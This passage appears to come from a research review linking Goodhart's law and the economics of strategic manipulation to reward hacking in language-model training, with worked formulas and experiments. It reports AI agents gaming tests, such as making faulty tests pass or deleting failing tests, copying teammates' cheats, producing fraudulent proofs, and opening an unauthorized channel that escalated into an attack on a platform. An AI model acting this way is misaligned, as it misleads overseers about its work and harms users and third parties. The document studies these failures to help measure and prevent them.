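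They interpret the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Regressional Goodhart makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but with normally distributed noise it can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They don't expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments, because "the models involved are not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warn that their curves might no longer hold once models are powerful enough, which limits what the results imply for the far more capable systems trained since.

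Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now have one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log C and K)

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. This accounts for the square-root rise in the 2022 curves. It also gives a rough guide to when to stop: once K reaches about log C, further optimization has nothing more to gain and may do harm. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases √log C by only 40%.

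The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, although a plain log C did about as well for the smallest proxy. The gold reward was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger policies and larger judges were both associated with higher gold scores, but it tested only 16 configurations, too few to establish a general law.

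Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of retraining should add an amount proportional to log k to the true reward, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. Wolf and colleagues later found that retraining slows the decline but also with diminishing gains, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also cites a result by Khalaf and colleagues that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods like best-of-n. That result must depend on the kind of error in the proxy, because with some kinds the true reward never falls.

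### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose half of all answers are good (G = 1) and half are poor (G = 0). Each answer's score is G plus an error independent of its quality, and a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of kept answers that are good under three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

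| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass a threshold of 5, a good answer needs an error above 4 and a poor one needs an error above 5. With normal errors, an error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4, so nearly everything that passes is good. With exponential errors, it is 2.7 times rarer, and this ratio is the same at every threshold, so beyond a certain point stricter selection doesn't raise the share of good answers. With the power law, an error above 100 is almost as common as one above 99, so being good hardly helps an answer pass a high threshold, and strict selection picks out large errors.

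El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for continuous goals. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. For heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law, they suggest as a rough limit that selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

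In the table, strict selection at worst undoes its own benefit. It can do much more harm if the size of the error depends on quality. Suppose good answers have the normal errors and poor answers have the power-law ones. At a threshold of 5, only 0.4% of the answers that pass are good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

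Majka and El-Mhamdi study this dependence further. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the goal without limit, even as the goal's correlation with the metric among the selected options shrinks to zero. They call this case benign. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that example, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which outputs have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

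The Goodhart bias in Hennessy and Goodhart's basic model has no tail at all, because it is the same for everyone.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not remove the danger from heavy-tailed error. Under the earlier power law, the error exceeds 1,000 with a probability of one in a billion. If the policy raises this probability to one in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by at least 1, while the KL divergence is only about 0.013. Going further into the tail gives a larger gain with an even smaller divergence. A policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and doing no better on the true goal. If the error and the true reward are instead independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit.

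Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both looked mostly light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring about this extreme failure, at least for models of that generation. But the researchers doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality, and the falling gold reward in the 2022 experiments also suggests that they are not.

Even small, rare errors can do great damage. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model that occasionally produces bad outputs which an AI judge overrates. Suppose, for example, that 99% of outputs are worth 0 and the judge scores them correctly, while 1% are worth −1 and the judge gives them +1. A sample of 50 typical outputs has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones, so the judge may well look perfect. If the policy is then trained against the judge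 with a KL penalty of k = 0.1, the best policy under that objective multiplies the relative probability of each bad output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 99.6% of its outputs are bad.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose collecting expert labels on outputs that the policy might produce after optimization, and using them to correct the judge before training against it. In experiments on clinical notes and a sycophancy task, this reduced reward hacking, while labels on the starting model's typical outputs did not. Hennessy and Goodhart also test a rule against the behaviour it would provoke, but they can calculate that behaviour from known costs, whereas Dandapanthula and colleagues must search for it.

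## Where the two positions part when the optimizer is a trained AI system

Hennessy and Goodhart can calculate how people will respond to a scoring rule because they assume that the cost of manipulation is known, the list of covariates is complete, and the agents' goals stay the same. The first assumption is more realistic for an AI system in training than for a borrower, but the other two are much less realistic for the AI system.

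### The KL penalty as a manipulation cost

A KL penalty can work exactly like the cost that borrowers pay to manipulate their data. Hennessy and Goodhart don't discuss this, but the derivation is short. We can describe each output by a few numerical features, such as its length and how confident it sounds. Suppose these features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's outputs, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

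Training maximizes the average reward minus k times the KL divergence from the starting model. By a standard result, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, also use, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward/k) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With normally distributed features, this moves the average of each feature and leaves its spread alone:

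shift in a feature = its weight in the reward ÷ k

The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is half the sum of the squared shifts, so the policy's total charge is

(k/2) × the sum of the squared shifts

This is Hennessy and Goodhart's quadratic cost with c = k. With weights of 2 and −1 and k = 4, the features move by 0.5 and −0.25, the average reward rises by 1.25, and the charge is 0.625. These figures are the same as for the borrowers in the earlier example.

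The lender in Kenya would have needed months of experiments to learn c, whereas an AI developer chooses k. But the penalty depends only on how unusual the new outputs are for the starting model. Suppose a coding model fixes a difficult bug in 1% of its attempts and deletes the failing test in another 1%. Raising either rate to 10% incurs the same penalty. And if some features vary more than others, the ones that vary most are the easiest to move. For the same weight, a feature with a variance of 4 shifts four times as far as one with a variance of 1, whether or not the shift does harm.

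The charge also isn't a loss to anyone. Hennessy and Goodhart's social planner wants less manipulation because borrowers pay for it. In training, the losses fall on the people who use the outputs, and k doesn't include those losses.

Real training may also stop well short of the best policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with the theoretical limit on a summarization task and a safety task, using models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. At every KL distance they tested, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of the possible gain in reward, even after extensive tuning, while best-of-n came close to the limit. So a developer who knows k and the reward still can't be sure how the policy will respond.

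In the same work, the researchers estimate the effect of ideal training from the starting model's outputs alone, usually with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt. A developer could use their formula to forecast how much longer or more confident the answers will become, then train the model and compare the results with the forecast. If the forecasts held up across several different rewards, Hennessy and Goodhart's method of calculating the response in advance would be usable here too.

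### Correcting the score does not correct the policy

When all agents have the same absolute costs, Hennessy and Goodhart remove the bias by lowering the intercept. In training, this would not change the policy's outputs. Subtracting 5 from every reward, for example, divides all the factors e^(reward/k) by the same number, and the rescaling cancels that division.

Suppose correctness and a confident tone each have a weight of 1 in the reward, but weights of 1 and −2 in the true goal, because a confident tone misleads people. With k = 0.5, both features rise by 2, so the average reward goes up by 4 while the true goal goes down by 2. Subtracting 6 from the reward would make it accurate on average, which would help anyone using it to report quality, but users would still get the worse answers. The lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's model doesn't have this problem, because manipulation there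 has no effect on whether a borrower repays.

In general, if the reward has weights w and the true goal has weights v, the true goal changes by

v·w ÷ k

where v·w means multiplying the two weights for each feature and adding up the results. This is somewhat reassuring, because v·w is also the covariance between the reward and the true goal among the starting model's outputs. The goal can fall only if the two were negatively correlated before training. In the example the correlation is about −0.3, and human grades on a modest sample would probably reveal it.

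But the reassurance depends on everything being linear. As k gets smaller, the true goal in this model either rises steadily or falls steadily, so matching the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured takes a different goal, such as one with diminishing returns. Suppose the only feature is length, which starts with an average of zero, and the true goal is length − length²/4. Shifting length by a changes the average goal by a − a²/4, which peaks at a = 2 and is negative beyond a = 4. The distance d in Gao and colleagues' formulas is a/√2 here, so this is their best-of-n curve, with α about 1.4 and β = 0.5.

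### Choosing the reward with the response in mind

A designer who can predict the policy's response may do better by training on something other than the true goal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg game in which the provider of the reward model moves first and the language model responds with the best policy under a KL penalty.

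In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. With k = 1, training on the user's real values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Training on exaggerated values of 0 and 3 raises the share to 69% and the average real value to 1.69.

This example makes the method look more novel than it is, because tripling the gap between two rewards has the same effect as cutting k to a third. With more answers, the best reward takes a different form. Wang and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and some maximum, and prove that the designer should give the maximum to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold is the average value that the resulting policy delivers, so it differs between prompts.

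For example, suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the starting model gives them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that k = 1 and the maximum reward is 2. Training on the real values gives an average value of 1.35. Withholding the reward from the answer worth 1 raises the average to 1.43.

Gamba and Hennessy also sometimes exaggerate, but they do so to make all borrowers manipulate equally so the lender can correct for it, whereas Wang and colleagues want to overcome the starting model's habits. Their guarantee assumes that the learned reward is the user's true values, which alignment researchers doubt. If the user in the political example preferred the left-leaning answer, with the values reversed, exaggeration would lower the average value from 1.77 to 1.31. The cap on rewards limits such damage but doesn't prevent it. In their experiments, the method won or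 tied at least 66% of comparisons on average, although the judge was GPT-4, which is itself a proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the opposite approach. They assume only that the proxy has a certain correlation with the true reward under a reference policy, and train the system to perform as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. Across five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for any other behaviour.

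Whether to exaggerate or be cautious depends on how accurately the reward model scores the kinds of outputs the policy will produce as it trains. Developers could find out which works better by having people grade outputs from policies trained both ways.

### Averaging reward models

Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging two models can halve manipulation costs, and this result carries over to the KL penalty. But a smaller penalty only means that the policy moves less, which a larger penalty coefficient k would also achieve. Developers who average reward models instead hope that the models' errors will cancel.

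Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this works if the models' errors average out to zero. The shortfall in true reward then shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so halving it takes about four times as many models. But adding more models will not remove an error they share.

Shared errors are common in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some hacks survived because all the members made similar mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with four evaluators from different model families, one of them the model in training. Averaging them made the reward smoother, but the model still found strategies that worked on all of them.

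*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes shared errors that matter from those that don't. If all the evaluators overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the choice between answers doesn't change, just as it wouldn't if the intercept changed. But if they all overrate long answers, the policy can exploit this error however many evaluators there are.

### Qualities that nobody scores

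A lender knows which covariates are on the application form, but an AI developer may not know all the ways an output can be good or bad. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this alone makes reward hacking inevitable. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of employees who neglect the work their employer can't measure.

In their version, an AI agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's true goal, in proportions g and 1 − g. It acts as if the aspects had these weights:

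- Covered: g × weight in the evaluation + (1 − g) × true weight
- Not covered: (1 − g) × true weight

Wang and Huang prove that aspects the evaluation doesn't cover never get more effort than they should and typically get less, which lowers overall quality. Suppose that making code work and making it readable each have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation rewards only working code, also with a weight of 1. Let g be 0.5, and let the quality of each aspect be the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into making the code work and 20% into readability, and total quality is 5.1% lower than with an even split.

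In the KL calculation, an unscored feature that is independent of the scored ones doesn't change. But Wang and Huang's agent neglects readability because effort it spends on one aspect can't go to another. Developers could test which is closer to the truth by grading the readability of a model's code before and after training it only to write working code.

Their assumptions are stronger than they suggest. They say the theorem holds for any evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality itself, and they count a single overall score as one dimension. But a single score that weights every aspect exactly as the designer does would cause no distortion. The proof applies only to evaluations that ignore some aspects completely. Many real evaluations do this, but having fewer dimensions than quality doesn't make it mathematically necessary.

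They also argue that tools make the problem worse without limit. If every pair of tools can interact well or badly, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluation budgets grow more slowly, so the share of aspects covered falls toward zero. But distortion doesn't necessarily grow as coverage falls, because it also depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards the aspects it scores. If the coding example had 100 equally important aspects and still only one scored, the loss would be 0.5%, because the agent would divide its remaining effort evenly among the other 99. If the evaluation's weight on the scored aspect also rose to 100, the loss would be 80%.

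Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable system would put effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate, which the borrowers in Hennessy and Goodhart's paper cannot do.

Developers can search for errors they haven't thought of. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train one language model to write answers and another to write alternatives that make an ensemble of preference models disagree as much as possible. People can then label those pairs. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, this method found more pairs that the ensemble ranked incorrectly. It can't reliably find mistakes that all the preference models share, since they may agree on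 the wrong answer.

### Agents that copy one another

The agents in Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis each respond to the rule on their own. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that AI agents also respond to each other. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

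| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Teammates' work, all honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The faulty tests and the ban on cheating were the same throughout. A statistician who measured the cost of manipulation on isolated agents would badly underestimate how much a team would manipulate.

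Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method. There is some evidence for each. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters, but most agents still copied. In the economic model's terms, the method reduces the effort manipulation takes, while permission changes what the agent is willing to do.

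The response also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of the same kind. There are signs that cheating spreads between agents in other settings too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent mathematical proofs spreading through a library that agents shared. Formenti and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents set up an unauthorized channel to communicate during internal evaluations, and their pursuit of the score escalated into a coordinated attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

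### When training changes the goals

Within a single conversation, 70% of Vaid's agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect seems to disappear when the conversation ends.

Training can have more lasting effects. Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which Vaid cites, found that teaching language models to hack harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour more broadly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that such models learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task, and cites evidence that the resulting behaviour can survive later safety training. More reinforcement learning may not help either, since *Reward Hacking in Language Model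 Agents* (2026) reports that it failed to correct reward hacking in a set of simple test environments.

The structural approach relies on preferences and costs staying the same when the policy changes. This is a serious difficulty if training on a reward changes what the system pursues, because its preferences then depend on the reward. A forecast based on the old preferences can fail for the same reason as the regressions that Lucas criticized.

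The costs can change as well. Suppose a developer trains a model in four rounds, starting each round from the result of the last. In the linear case, each round moves the features by their weights divided by k. After four rounds they have moved as far as they would have in one round with a quarter of the penalty, even though k never changed.

The path that training takes may matter too. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of updates changed much more in training runs that led to reward hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. The formula for the best policy doesn't account for the training path, since it depends only on the starting model, the reward and k.

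How much this matters is an empirical question. Researchers could estimate how a model responds to several randomly chosen rewards early in training, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone owners, and use the estimates to predict how a later version will respond to a new reward. AI systems are convenient for this because researchers can train copies of the same model, each on a different reward.
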